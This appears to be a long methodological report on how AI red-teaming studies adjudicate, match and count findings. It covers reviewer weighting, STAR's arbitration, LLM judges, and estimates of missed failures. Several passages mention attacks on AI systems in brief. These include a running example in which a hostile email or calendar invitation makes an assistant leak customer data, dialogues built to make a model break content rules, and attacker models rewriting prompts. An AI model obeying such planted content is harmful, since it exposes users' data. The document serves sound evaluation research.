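The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to provide the benefits of discussion without letting one person dominate. Experts answer privately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and answer again, often for several rounds. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Many of those studies used forecasts or factual questions with a known answer, so accuracy was easier to measure than it would be for ratings of an attack's severity.

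Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, used a version of Delphi in a RAND red-team study. Teams playing attackers wrote operational plans, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Four adjudicators with expertise in biology and four with expertise in security scored the plans for feasibility in their own field. The scale ran from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. The study then combined the two feasibility scores, *B* and *S*, into a viability score with a geometric mean:

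*V* = √(*B* × *S*)

A plan that scores 3 for both has a viability of 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3. This scoring method suits failure paths in which every part has to work, because a strong step can't make up for a hopeless one.

The adjudicators sent in their first scores before a two-day meeting. For each plan, the person who gave the lowest score explained it first, followed by the person who gave the highest. Those in between added anything the others had missed, and everyone then gave a final score. The adjudicators met in person and knew who had given the extreme scores, unlike in a classic Delphi.

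The report does not mention hiding from the adjudicators which teams had used a language model. Two of the eight adjudicators worked for RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon Scientific, the organisations that supplied all 45 red teamers. Some adjudicators may therefore have judged plans by people they knew.

Mouton and colleagues describe the changes after discussion as modest, but also report that formal adjudication lowered scores by more than 0.50 on average. The lowest scorers may have noticed flaws that the others missed, or hearing the harshest view first may have led the others to lower their scores. Starting a random half of the discussions with the highest scorer would help separate these explanations.

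One team finished late, and its plan was scored by only four people and skipped the adjudication meeting. The plan's viability score of 5.24 was the highest of the 15, ahead of a plan with 5.11. If adjudication had lowered its score by the average amount, it would have come second. Findings that skip a stage of review shouldn't be ranked with those that went through it.

### Weighting reviewers by their error rates

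A majority vote counts every reviewer equally, even if one accepts nearly everything. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate each reviewer's error rates and the right answers together. Its example comes from medicine, where clinicians may record different answers about the same patient.

Suppose half of all findings are valid. Reviewers 1 and 2 are lenient, and each accepts 95% of valid findings and 60% of invalid ones. Reviewer 3 is careful and accepts 90% of valid findings but only 5% of invalid ones. Reviewers 1 and 2 accept a finding and reviewer 3 rejects it:

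- If the finding is valid, these three verdicts have a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.090.
- If it is invalid, they have a probability of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.342.

Because valid and invalid findings are equally common, the probability that this one is valid is 0.090/(0.090 + 0.342), or about 21%, so the weighted verdict is to reject it even though the majority accepted it.

In practice, nobody knows the error rates at the start, so the method begins with a rough probability that each finding is valid, such as the share of reviewers who accepted it. It uses these probabilities to estimate how often each reviewer accepts valid and invalid findings, then uses those rates to recalculate the probabilities, as in the example. It repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

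The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If reviewers 1 and 2 used the same summary tool and always gave the same verdict, their two acceptances would count as one, and the probability would fall to about 14%. Shared mistakes can distort the result more when error rates are unknown, because the method may rate two reviewers who make the same mistake as reliable and the one who disagrees as careless. A small study also provides few verdicts from which to estimate the rates. Planted findings with known answers help with both problems. Even with them, the method is unsuitable for conflicts of values, because it would assign a high error rate to a reviewer with an unusual view.

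### STAR's arbitrators

The best-documented adjudication procedure in AI red teaming gives the adjudicator the reviewers' reasons. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, collected 8,360 dialogues in which 225 people tried to make a language model break one rule of a content policy. The dialogues averaged about 16 turns. Two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't break the rule" and explained their ratings in writing.

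When the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the dialogue and both explanations, then gave their own rating and explanation. In the instructions, the researchers asked for the arbitrator's honest opinion and promised not to tell the annotators the outcome. The researchers kept all three ratings.

Weidinger and colleagues found that most arbitrators partly agreed with each annotator instead of picking a side. They often identified the word in dispute, such as "promotes" in the question of whether a fictional story about a stereotype promotes it. Annotators also disagreed about whether a disclaimer excused harmful content, and whether a model had broken a rule if the attacker tricked it into doing so. These disagreements mostly come from faults in the criterion, and the organisers could settle each one with a one-sentence clarification.

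The two-step trigger misses some disagreements about whether the model failed. If one annotator chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other "probably didn't", their ratings are only one step apart, so no arbitrator sees the dialogue. A study that needs a yes-or-no verdict to count failures should send these cases to an adjudicator as well.

Weidinger and colleagues did not report how often arbitration happened, although they told participants in the instructions that it would be rare. They also did not test whether arbitrators reached better verdicts than a vote or a discussion would have. Their evidence is a reading of the explanations, which shows that people took the task seriously. Other red teams don't seem to have adopted the full procedure since.

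#### Who should decide

STAR also matched annotators and arbitrators to the subject. Medical professionals judged medical dialogues, fact-checkers judged those about public debate, and members of the targeted group normally judged hate speech and stereotypes. To test the effect of matching, the researchers also gave some of the dialogues about demographic groups to outsiders. For hate speech, members of the group said the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with about 40% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

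The combined result is less clear. Members found a violation in 45% of cases, but for outsiders the paper's text gives 30% while its tables give 38% and 39%. The combined rate is an average of the rates for the two rules, so it can't be lower than both, yet even the table figures are. The outsiders' combined rate therefore seems more likely to be about 40% than 30%.

Members of the group objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. They may have recognised something outsiders missed, which would be a difference in expertise, or wanted a stricter standard, which would be a difference in values. Either way, a random panel with few members of the group would usually outvote them.

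### Whether adjudicators should see earlier verdicts

Written reasons save an adjudicator time. If a reviewer writes that the outgoing filter blocked the message in line 412, the adjudicator can go straight to that line. But reasons also influence how the adjudicator sees the question, and the adjudicator may choose a well-written wrong explanation over a careless correct one. This is more likely when the adjudicator knows the reviewers' names and reputations.

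*Peerify* hid which model had produced each label and randomised the order in which the human saw them. This prevents a preference for one source or for the first answer, but the human still starts with two suggestions, so the reported rate at which neither was right, one case in ten, might be too low. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* had its adjudicator work through the material in the same four passes as the annotators, with the same information withheld until each pass. An adjudicator who knew the final answer from the start might judge the early steps by whether they led to it.

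An adjudicator could judge the evidence and lock a verdict before reading the two reviewers' reasons, much like the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing an AI tool's output. The adjudicator would then read those reasons and record a final verdict. The locked verdict gives an independent third opinion, and the final one can use everything the reviewers noticed. This takes longer, but only for disputed findings.

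An adjudicator who receives only disputed findings will know that the reviewers disagreed, even if their verdicts are hidden. The coordinator can hide which findings are disputed by mixing in some on which the reviewers agreed. Checking these also lets the adjudicator correct mistakes that both reviewers made, which never show up as disputes. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will disagree on 18% of findings and both be wrong on 1%. The share on which both are wrong will be higher if they have the same training or tools.

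### Endpoint committees in clinical trials

Large clinical trials have the most developed form of blinded adjudication. A trial of a heart drug may run in hundreds of hospitals, whose doctors could define a heart attack differently, so the organisers write one definition and appoint an endpoint committee of outside specialists. Staff collect the test results and notes for each suspected heart attack and remove anything that reveals the treatment. Often, two specialists judge each case separately, and a third specialist or the whole committee settles disagreements.

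Committees can change many individual verdicts. PURSUIT tested an anti-clotting drug in nearly 11,000 patients with severe chest pain caused by heart disease. *Disagreements Between Central Clinical Events Committee and Site Investigator Assessments of Myocardial Infarction Endpoints in an International Clinical Trial* (Mahaffey et al., 2001) reports that the trial's review committee disagreed with the local doctors in about 20% of the cases it reviewed. According to the local doctors, about 8% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack within 30 days, compared with 10% on placebo. The committee's figures were 14.2% and 15.7%, so the estimated reduction in risk was about a tenth instead of a fifth.

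On average, though, committees make little difference to the comparison between treatments. *Comparison of Central Adjudication of Outcomes and Onsite Outcome Assessment on Treatment Effect Estimates* (Ndounga Diakou et al., 2016) combined 47 trials with about 275,000 patients. The ratio between the treatment effects measured by committees and by local doctors averaged 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). In most of these trials the local doctors also didn't know who had received which treatment, so their mistakes would affect both groups about equally and largely cancel out in the comparison.

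Red-team organisers can't rely on this, because reviewers may misjudge one side's findings more often than the other's. Many red-team studies also need the number of valid findings itself, the kind of figure that changed most in PURSUIT. Blinded adjudication may therefore matter more for red teaming than the trial average suggests, although nobody seems to have measured this.

#### Appeals

An assessor may want to appeal when reviewers reject a finding, and a developer may want to appeal when they accept one. Appeals can correct mistakes, but they can also favour the side with more time or more at stake. Suppose reviewers accept 30 findings from the experts and 30 from a red-team model, and wrongly reject ten from each. The company that runs the model appeals all ten rejections and wins eight. The experts, who have gone back to their jobs, appeal two and win both. The model now has 38 accepted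 findings and the experts have 32, although the two sides' reports were equally good.

The coordinator can avoid this by reopening the same proportion of each side's rejected and accepted findings, chosen at random. If the organisers allow appeals, they should accept only arguments about the evidence or the criterion, hide the finding's source from whoever hears the appeal, and publish the counts from before and after appeals.

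### Agreement after discussion

Reliability means that people who work separately from the same instructions give similar answers, so it can't be measured from verdicts that reviewers have agreed on together. If two reviewers settled every dispute by tossing a coin and both writing down the result, their final verdicts would agree perfectly (kappa = 1), but another pair of reviewers would probably reach different verdicts.

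Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured agreement at each stage of such a process in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They built a set of 240 web requests, including 200 attacks. Three security annotators scored explanations of each request's purpose and rated the request's severity on a five-level scale.

| Stage | Weighted kappa for explanations |
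|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 0.22–0.41 |
| Separate scoring again, with clearer descriptions of the scores | 0.53–0.65 |
| After feedback and discussion to consensus | 0.93–0.97 |

The increase to 0.53–0.65 suggests that the clearer scale helped, although the annotators were scoring requests they had seen before. The last increase shows only that they settled their differences. Sun and colleagues themselves describe the final figures as convergence, not as evidence of reliability.

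The first round also showed where the scale needed work. Annotators scored each explanation separately for accuracy, completeness and attention to context. Kappa was already between 0.71 and 0.80 for context, but it was at most 0.24 for accuracy and 0.29 for completeness. Severity also started at 0.71 to 0.80, so the annotators needed much less help with it. The final values of 0.93–0.97 alone would not show which instructions had caused trouble.

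Sun and colleagues base their evidence of reliability on a fourth expert, who checked 200 entries. The intraclass correlation between this expert's scores for explanations and the agreed scores was 0.854, and 92.5% of the expert's scores were within half a point of the agreed ones. The correlation was lower for disguised attacks, at 0.726. Weighted kappa for severity was 0.82. This is a better test than the annotators' agreement with each other, because the fourth expert took no part in their discussions. How much better depends on whether the expert scored the entries before seeing the agreed answers, and the term "re-verification" doesn't make that clear.

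Sun and colleagues later had two experts score 150 further attacks in two batches. After calibration, the intraclass correlations for explanations were 0.718 and 0.738. These can't be compared directly with the weighted kappas of 0.93–0.97, but they suggest that agreement on new cases is well below what those figures might lead a reader to expect. Red-team organisers can run the same kind of check by giving a new reviewer the criterion and a random sample of findings, without the settled verdicts.

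### Keeping the disagreement in the record

Weidinger and colleagues argue that disagreement can reflect different legitimate views, but that red teaming must produce clear safety recommendations. They therefore ask for a further judgement and keep the earlier ones. A red-team study can publish each reviewer's first verdict, the final verdict, the cause of the disagreement and the adjudicator's reason, with names removed.

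Suppose reviewers judge 40 findings. They agree that 24 are valid and 10 are invalid, and disagree about six. The adjudicator accepts three of the six because a reviewer had misread the log, and rejects one because the log was from the wrong system version. The last two depend on how much harm is enough for a finding to count as valid. The study can report 27 valid findings and two disputed ones, or a range of 27 to 29 valid findings. It should not widen the range to 24–30, because the adjudicator has resolved four disputes with evidence.

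Too many open verdicts would let each side quote the count it prefers. The organisers should therefore choose in advance which count is the main result and how it treats disputed findings. They should also allow open verdicts only when reviewers disagree about values or when nobody can obtain the evidence needed to decide, so that reviewers can't use them to avoid difficult work.

A developer deciding what to repair can use a different threshold from the study's. The finding accepted by two lenient reviewers and rejected by a careful one had a 21% chance of being valid, so a count of valid findings would leave it out. But the developer should investigate it if ignoring a real leak would cost more than about five times as much as investigating the report.

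## Using language models as judges and matchers

A red-team model can produce findings faster than experts can compare them. Two thousand findings form 1,999,000 pairs, and at one minute per pair a person would need more than 33,000 hours to compare them all. Organisers can give some of this work to a language model. A model judge applies the validity criterion to a finding, and a model matcher applies the matching rule to a pair. Someone also has to check the model's work, because the eight automated evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared split on about one response in nine.

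### What goes into the prompt

A matcher's prompt contains the rule, the two findings and instructions for the answer. For paths A and B, in which a hostile email and a hostile calendar invitation each make the assistant send out customer data, the instructions could read:

> Two findings match if the narrowest repair that would stop one would also stop the other, even after the attacker reworded the attack. Compare the findings below in one or two sentences, naming the fields you relied on. Then rate them from 1 (certainly different) to 5 (certainly the same). If a field you need is missing, answer "cannot tell".

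The prompt should then give a few solved examples, the same ones that human matchers receive. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar prompt, which defines five ratings, illustrates each one and asks for comments before the rating. The comparison should come before the rating because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, so a comparison written afterwards can only justify the rating, not inform it. Organisers can also run each pair twice, swapping the two findings, to see whether their order affects the rating.

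### Matching findings to a known vulnerability

The most encouraging evidence comes from software security. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested five AI tools on 50 functions (small units of a program), each with a known vulnerability. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judged whether each finding described the known vulnerability. It had access to the vulnerability's public description, the developer's note about the repair and the code change.

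Two doctoral students in security independently labelled a random sample of 50 findings without seeing GPT-5.4's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with GPT-5.4 on 48. In both disagreements, GPT-5.4 had wrongly rejected a real match. Liu and Böhme also checked every match that GPT-5.4 had accepted, more than 120 in all, and found one false acceptance.

The 96% agreement is weak evidence about missed matches, because most findings described something other than the known vulnerability. GPT-5.4 accepted roughly one in seven of the 912 findings the tools submitted. At that rate, it would have accepted about seven of the 50 sampled findings, and the two it missed would bring the real matches in the sample to about nine. Two misses out of nine would be compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 60%.

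Liu and Böhme's analysis of their own tool, CREED, gives a better estimate of how often GPT-5.4 misses a match. CREED seemed to have missed 11 of the 50 vulnerabilities, but when they checked those cases, they found that it had correctly described two of them. GPT-5.4 had therefore overlooked 2 of the 41 vulnerabilities that CREED found, or 5%. They don't report the same analysis for the other four tools.

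Matching two free descriptions is probably harder than matching a finding to a known fault. Liu and Böhme could compare each finding with a confirmed fault and the code change that fixed it. Each finding also concerned a single function, so there were few other faults to confuse with the right one. An expert's report and a red-team model's report may both be incomplete or wrong. If one attributes the failure to the email filter and the other to the assistant's obedience, the matcher has no documented answer to check them against. No study seems to have compared the two tasks directly, so the difference in accuracy is unknown.

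Free descriptions also produce many more pairs, few of which are real matches. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,999,000 pairs are real matches. A matcher that wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the remaining pairs will add about 2,000 false matches, twice the number of real ones.

### Rating how closely two descriptions match

Stringham and colleagues already knew which school maths topics and exam subjects caused language models the most errors. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rate how closely automatically written descriptions of the questions models often get wrong matched those topics, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. "Requires addition of fractions" received a 3 against a topic that covered both adding and subtracting fractions, and a 2 against word problems with fractions.

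Weighted kappa between o3-mini and a human judge was 0.838 with quadratic weights and 0.744 with linear weights. Both figures are fairly high, but they are based on one person's ratings and only one of the four methods used to generate descriptions. Another person might have interpreted the scale differently.

The paper also reports a mean absolute difference of only 0.051 points between the two sets of ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the kappas. If penalties are proportional to the size of the disagreement, kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average difference to the average difference expected by chance. A kappa of 0.744 would then imply a chance difference of just 0.2 points, which would require nearly all the ratings to be the same. But this method's average scores ranged from about 2.2 to 4.5 across the tests. The 0.051 may instead be the difference between the two judges' averages,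 which can be small even if they disagree about many descriptions.

Organisers also need a cutoff score to count matches. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions rated 4 were generally detailed enough, while those rated 3 often left out something important. If a match requires at least a 4, a disagreement between 3 and 4 changes the count and one between 4 and 5 doesn't, but weighted kappa penalises both equally. Organisers should therefore also report how often the model and the experts fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

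### When model judges approve failures

Model judges did much worse in a medical study. *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 outputs about rare diseases that medical experts had scored at 0.25 or lower, out of 1, on some aspect such as the diagnosis or the reasoning. Four model judges received the case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

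| Judge | Failures approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 of 138 (100%) |

The totals differ because two judges sometimes gave unusable scores. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of wrong diagnoses, but 97.0% of the outputs that had failed for weighing alternative diagnoses poorly. It could compare a diagnosis with the correct one, but had no reference answer for the reasoning. Having a reference helps explain why GPT-5.4 did so well with documented vulnerabilities. But a reference isn't enough for every model, since Llama approved 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

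All four judges are small or older models, so current ones may do better. The set also contained only failures, so it can't show how often the judges would reject good work. Still, a red-team model's report can be as fluent as these medical answers. A judge might accept a polished account of path A even though the log shows that a filter stopped the outgoing message. Organisers can test model judges for this by planting invalid findings, as they do with human reviewers.

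### Agreement from a shared rubric

Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score pieces of writing. When each judge wrote its own scoring guide, the correlation between their scores averaged about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when all three used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria. The paper attributes 62% of the agreement to this shared structure, calculated as the rise of 0.38 divided by 0.62.

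In one case, Claude and Gemini gave 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 to a business pitch for a Chinese tutoring company and praised its presentation. Neither mentioned that a 2021 policy had banned that kind of business. When told to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude gave the pitch 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

Song and colleagues conclude that the judges had agreed because they all rewarded polished writing. The pitch is consistent with that explanation, but the correlations are more simply explained by the judges' different scoring guides. Judges who measure different things would disagree even if each understood the text perfectly. The study also had no human scores to check the judgements against.

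Language models used as matchers still need a shared rule for what counts as a match, because otherwise their answers aren't comparable. Even when two models apply the same rule and agree that two findings match, they may both be relying on shared wording, such as "customer data", rather than an understanding of the attacks.

### Confirmation by several judges

Some automated red teams use a panel of models to confirm failures. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), an attacking model rewrote 45 test prompts to make a small Llama model break a written specification of correct behaviour. Three models, one of which was also the main attacker, judged each response. The system recorded a failure if all three judged the response a failure, and GPT-4o-mini decided split votes. The attacker had up to five attempts per prompt, and every prompt produced a confirmed failure.

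Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11 because nearly every verdict was "fail". The judges gave only seven "pass" verdicts, each on a different prompt, so no two of them agreed that a response was acceptable. Every prompt ended as a confirmed failure, so GPT-4o-mini must have sided with the majority all seven times, and a simple majority vote would have given the same result.

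The agreement figures also seem to come from the 30 prompts of the pilot, not the full 45. One judge passed one response and another passed three, so they can have disagreed at most four times. Four disagreements over 30 prompts would give the reported 87% agreement, but over 45 prompts agreement would be at least 91%.

Five of the seven split votes concerned prompts that tested whether the target followed instructions. One prompt asked for a summary in exactly three sentences and also for a detailed explanation. The target wrote several paragraphs, which two judges called a failure and the third accepted. The two requests are hard to combine, so clarifying the criterion was more important than holding another vote.

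Repeated attempts also give a panel more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly confirms 10% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will confirm at least one of five harmless responses 41% of the time. Khandelwal doesn't report checking the verdicts against human experts, so the number of real failures among the 45 is uncertain.

#### Judges related to the red-team model

In AdversaBench, Llama 3.3 70B both attacked and judged, and GPT-4o-mini was both the backup attacker and the tiebreaker. Llama passed one response, while the other two judges passed three each. That difference is too small to show that Llama favoured its own attacks, but the design can't rule it out.

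A judge from the red-team model's family may repeat the mistakes in the findings it judges. For instance, a model related to ARTEMIS might accept the same mistaken login. This would help only the red-team model in a comparison with human experts. Liu and Böhme reduced the risk by using an OpenAI model to judge tools that ran on Claude.

A judge may also give higher scores to answers in its own model family's style. M. and colleagues found that HuatuoGPT gave its own answers an average score of 0.882, while the other judges gave them 0.786. However, HuatuoGPT also approved every failure it scored, so it may score every model's answers too highly. To detect favouritism, organisers need to compare each judge's scores with experts' scores for the same answers and check whether the judge overscores its own family more than others.

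Choosing judges from different model families helps, but they still share many errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, by the same formula used for the effective number of reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were more correlated within families than across them on one dataset but not on another. Its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

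### Checking a model matcher against experts

Organisers should use pilot findings to choose the matcher's prompt, model version and cutoff, then measure its errors on new findings. Suppose 400 findings form 79,800 pairs, and the matching rule requires both findings in a pair to have the same outcome. Software removes the 75,000 pairs whose recorded outcomes differ, and the matcher rates the remaining 4,800. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a match.

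Experts then label a random tenth of the 4,800 pairs. This sample will contain only about 30 accepted pairs and 50 borderline ones, so the organisers add randomly chosen pairs from both groups until each has 100. Two experts label every pair separately, and an adjudicator settles their disagreements. None of them sees the matcher's rating, the source of the findings or which pairs the organisers added.

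| Matcher's rating | Pairs | Pairs labelled | Experts answer "same" | Estimated real matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 (accepted) | 300 | 100 | 90 | 270 |
| 3 (borderline, rejected) | 500 | 100 | 12 | 60 |
| 1 or 2 (rejected) | 4,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

About 30 of the 300 accepted pairs (10%) are false matches. The matcher also missed about 60 of the 330 real matches (18%). The corrected total of 330 is close to the original 300, even though the matcher misjudged about 90 pairs.

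The organisers have to scale up each row separately because they deliberately labelled extra pairs from the groups where matches are common. If they treated the 600 labelled pairs as one random sample, they would estimate that 102/600 of all pairs match, or 816, which is too high.

Finding no matches among 400 of the lowest-rated pairs is compatible with a true match rate of up to about 0.75%, or 30 missed matches among 4,000 pairs. Without the check on outcomes, the row for the lowest ratings would contain 79,000 pairs, and the same rate could mean nearly 600 missed matches.

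A corrected number of pairs doesn't give the number of different failures, because three reports of the same failure form three pairs. To count the different failures, experts would do better to check all 800 accepted and borderline pairs and correct the individual errors.

#### Correcting the number of valid findings

Statistical correction works better for a simple total, such as the number of valid findings. If a judge accepts a share *p* of all findings, including a share *h* of the valid ones and a share *f* of the invalid ones, the corrected share of valid findings is

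α = (*p* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines this correction with a confidence interval that also allows for uncertainty about *h* and *f*. If a judge with *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 accepts 600 of 1,000 findings, α is 0.5, so about 500 are valid. If the organisers estimated *h* from 100 valid findings and *f* from 100 invalid ones, the 95% interval runs from about 390 to 600.

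If experts labelled 200 random findings and ignored the judge, the interval would be narrower, about 430 to 570 if half were valid, so a judge this inaccurate is not worth using to estimate the total. With *h* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, using the judge would help, because the interval would be about 455 to 545.

The organisers also need separate values of *h* and *f* for each assessor. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the judge makes different errors on two equally vulnerable systems. Using the first system's *h* and *f* for both would change the measured rates from 60% and 46% to 50% and 27%, widening the false gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies such differences as the key risk of sharing one set of expert labels between models. It adds that small sets of labels make corrected figures unstable. Splitting 200 labelled findings equally between the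 human experts and the red-team model would leave only about 50 for estimating each value of *h* or *f*.

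## Comparing assessors and estimating what was missed

Suppose a panel of experts makes 10 valid findings about the company's assistant. A red-team model reports 12 findings, of which 5 match the experts'. If only those 5 are counted as valid, the model's estimated precision (the share of its findings that are valid) is 5/12, or 42%. Because the experts may have missed some real failures, blinded reviewers examine the other 7 findings. They accept 4, which raises the estimate to 9/12, or 75%.

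Recall, the share of the reference set that an assessor found, changes too. Against the experts' own list, the model scores 50% (5 of 10) and the experts automatically score 100%. Adding the model's four new findings gives a pooled list of 14, of which the model found 9 (64%) and the experts 10 (71%). Both sides found five of the 14, the experts alone found another five, and the model alone found four. This near-even split gives no reason to think that either side searches better. The example leaves out the experts' precision, which depends on how many of their reports the reviewers rejected.

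A usability study shows the same jump in precision. Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, gave GPT-4o 20 screenshots of a Brazilian website about mineral production. Three experts had already listed 66 problems with the site. GPT-4o produced 111 reports, of which 43 were duplicates. The researchers accepted 41 of the remaining 68, including 14 that matched the experts' problems. GPT-4o's precision was 21% if every unmatched report counts as an error, and 60% after review. Adding its 27 new problems to the experts' list gives 93, of which GPT-4o found 44% and the experts found 71%.

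The paper puts the share of false positives at 24.3%, but the total includes duplicates. Among distinct reports, the share was 40%. Nine of the 27 false positives concerned things that a screenshot can't show, such as a lack of feedback after a click, so GPT-4o might have done better with the working site.

The matching was also lenient. One of the 14 matches pairs GPT-4o's complaint about a dense, disorganised side menu with an expert's complaint that the filters by region "do not make sense". Fixing one would not necessarily fix the other, so a stricter matcher would probably have found fewer matches.

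### How a pooled list favours its contributors

A pooled list leaves out any failure that all its contributors missed, so it makes their recall look too high. If the company's assistant really had 28 failures, the model would have found 32% of them and the experts 36%.

An assessor who did not contribute to the pool is at a disadvantage. Suppose a second model makes eight valid findings, four of which are on the list of 14. Its recall would be 4/14 (29%), and its precision would seem to be 50%. Once reviewers accept its four new findings, the pool grows to 18. The second model's recall rises to 44%, while the first model's falls to 50% and the experts' to 56%. Reviewers therefore have to judge the unmatched findings of every new assessor.

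*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) pooled the usability problems that GPT-4, ten paid practitioners and five research assistants found in two mobile apps. After the researchers removed duplicates and reports they did not consider problems, 133 problems remained for one app and 113 for the other. GPT-4 found 73% and 77% of them. Each app's five practitioners together found 57% and 63%, and individually averaged 18% and 17%.

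Recall does not account for GPT-4's false reports. The researchers rejected 95 of its 279 distinct reports but only 9 of the practitioners' 156, so precision was 66% for GPT-4 and 94% for the practitioners. The practitioners received only $30 each and did worse on later tasks than on earlier ones. Higher pay might have narrowed the gap in recall.

Zhong and colleagues then scored two more models, Gemini and Claude, against the same 246 real problems. Gemini found 59% of them and Claude found 57%. The list of rejected reports grew from 104 to 147 when these models joined the comparison, but the list of real problems did not grow. Either the two models found no real problem that the others had missed, or the researchers did not add such problems to the list. If the researchers left problems out, the comparison would exaggerate GPT-4's lead over Gemini and Claude.

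### Comparing a model with one expert at a time

A model that shares few findings with an expert may still do as well as another expert would. Suppose two people wrote the experts' list of 10. One made seven findings and the other six, with three in common, so their any-two agreement is 3/10, or 30%. The model shares four findings with the first expert and three with the second, so its agreement with them is 4/12 (33%) and 3/12 (25%). It agrees with each expert about as much as the experts agree with each other.

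The model's agreement with the whole panel is 5/14, or 36%. This isn't comparable with the 30% agreement between two individuals, because a panel's combined list contains more findings to match than one person's.

No red-teaming study seems to have made this comparison on open lists, but a study of scientific peer review did. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 criticise 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They measured the share of one reviewer's comments that another also made. When comparing two people, they cut the first reviewer's list to the number of comments GPT-4 had made on the paper, so that longer human reviews would not distort the result.

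| Papers | GPT-4's comments that a given human also made | One human's comments that another also made |
|---|---|---|
| Nature journals | 30.85% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 35.25% |

An overlap of 31% should be judged against the overlap between two human reviewers, which is even lower. GPT-4's lead of two to four points is less secure, because GPT-4 also did the matching. When people checked its work, 78% of the matches it reported were real, and it had found 88% of the real ones. These figures combine pairs of human reviews with pairs that included GPT-4's own review, so they can't show whether it matched its own comments more leniently.

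Liang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's comments overlapped with those of human reviewers only because they were generic enough to fit any paper. They compared its review of one Nature paper with human reviews of a different paper in the same journal and field, and the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. Red-team organisers could run the same check by comparing a model's findings about one target with the experts' findings about another. This would expose a model that reports "vulnerable to prompt injection" for every target. The study did not check whether GPT-4's unmatched comments were correct, so it does not measure precision.

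#### When models agree with each other

Several models may add less variety than several experts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and four models assessed 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. Three experts answered questions about each paper without seeing the models' answers. The models tended to name similar limitations in a paper, while the experts named different, complementary ones. The models also wrote longer answers, which gave them more chances to overlap.

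The researchers checked 75 sets of free-text answers for information that the models included and the experts did not. They found 246 cases across the four models, and the assessed paper supported the model's information in 237 (96%). Treating the experts' answers as complete would have counted these supported additions as errors. But support from the paper is an easier test to pass than a validity criterion for red teaming, and the models often repeated the same limitations across papers.

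All four studies concern usability or scientific papers, where nobody is attacking a system and assessors seldom have to cause a failure. Their percentages may not apply to red teaming.

### Estimating what every assessor missed

None of these comparisons counts the failures that no assessor found. Guerino and colleagues' significance test sets that number at zero, although a free search can't establish what the number is. Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count animals, estimates the number from the overlap between two searches. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 estimate of fish numbers and a 1930 estimate of waterfowl, and apply it to any search by two people. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), others have used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

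Suppose one assessor makes 20 valid findings and another makes 15, with 10 in common. The second assessor found half of the first one's findings. If that assessor also found half of all the failures, the 15 findings are half of a total of 30. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of findings and *m* is the number in common. The two assessors found 25 different failures, so they missed about five.

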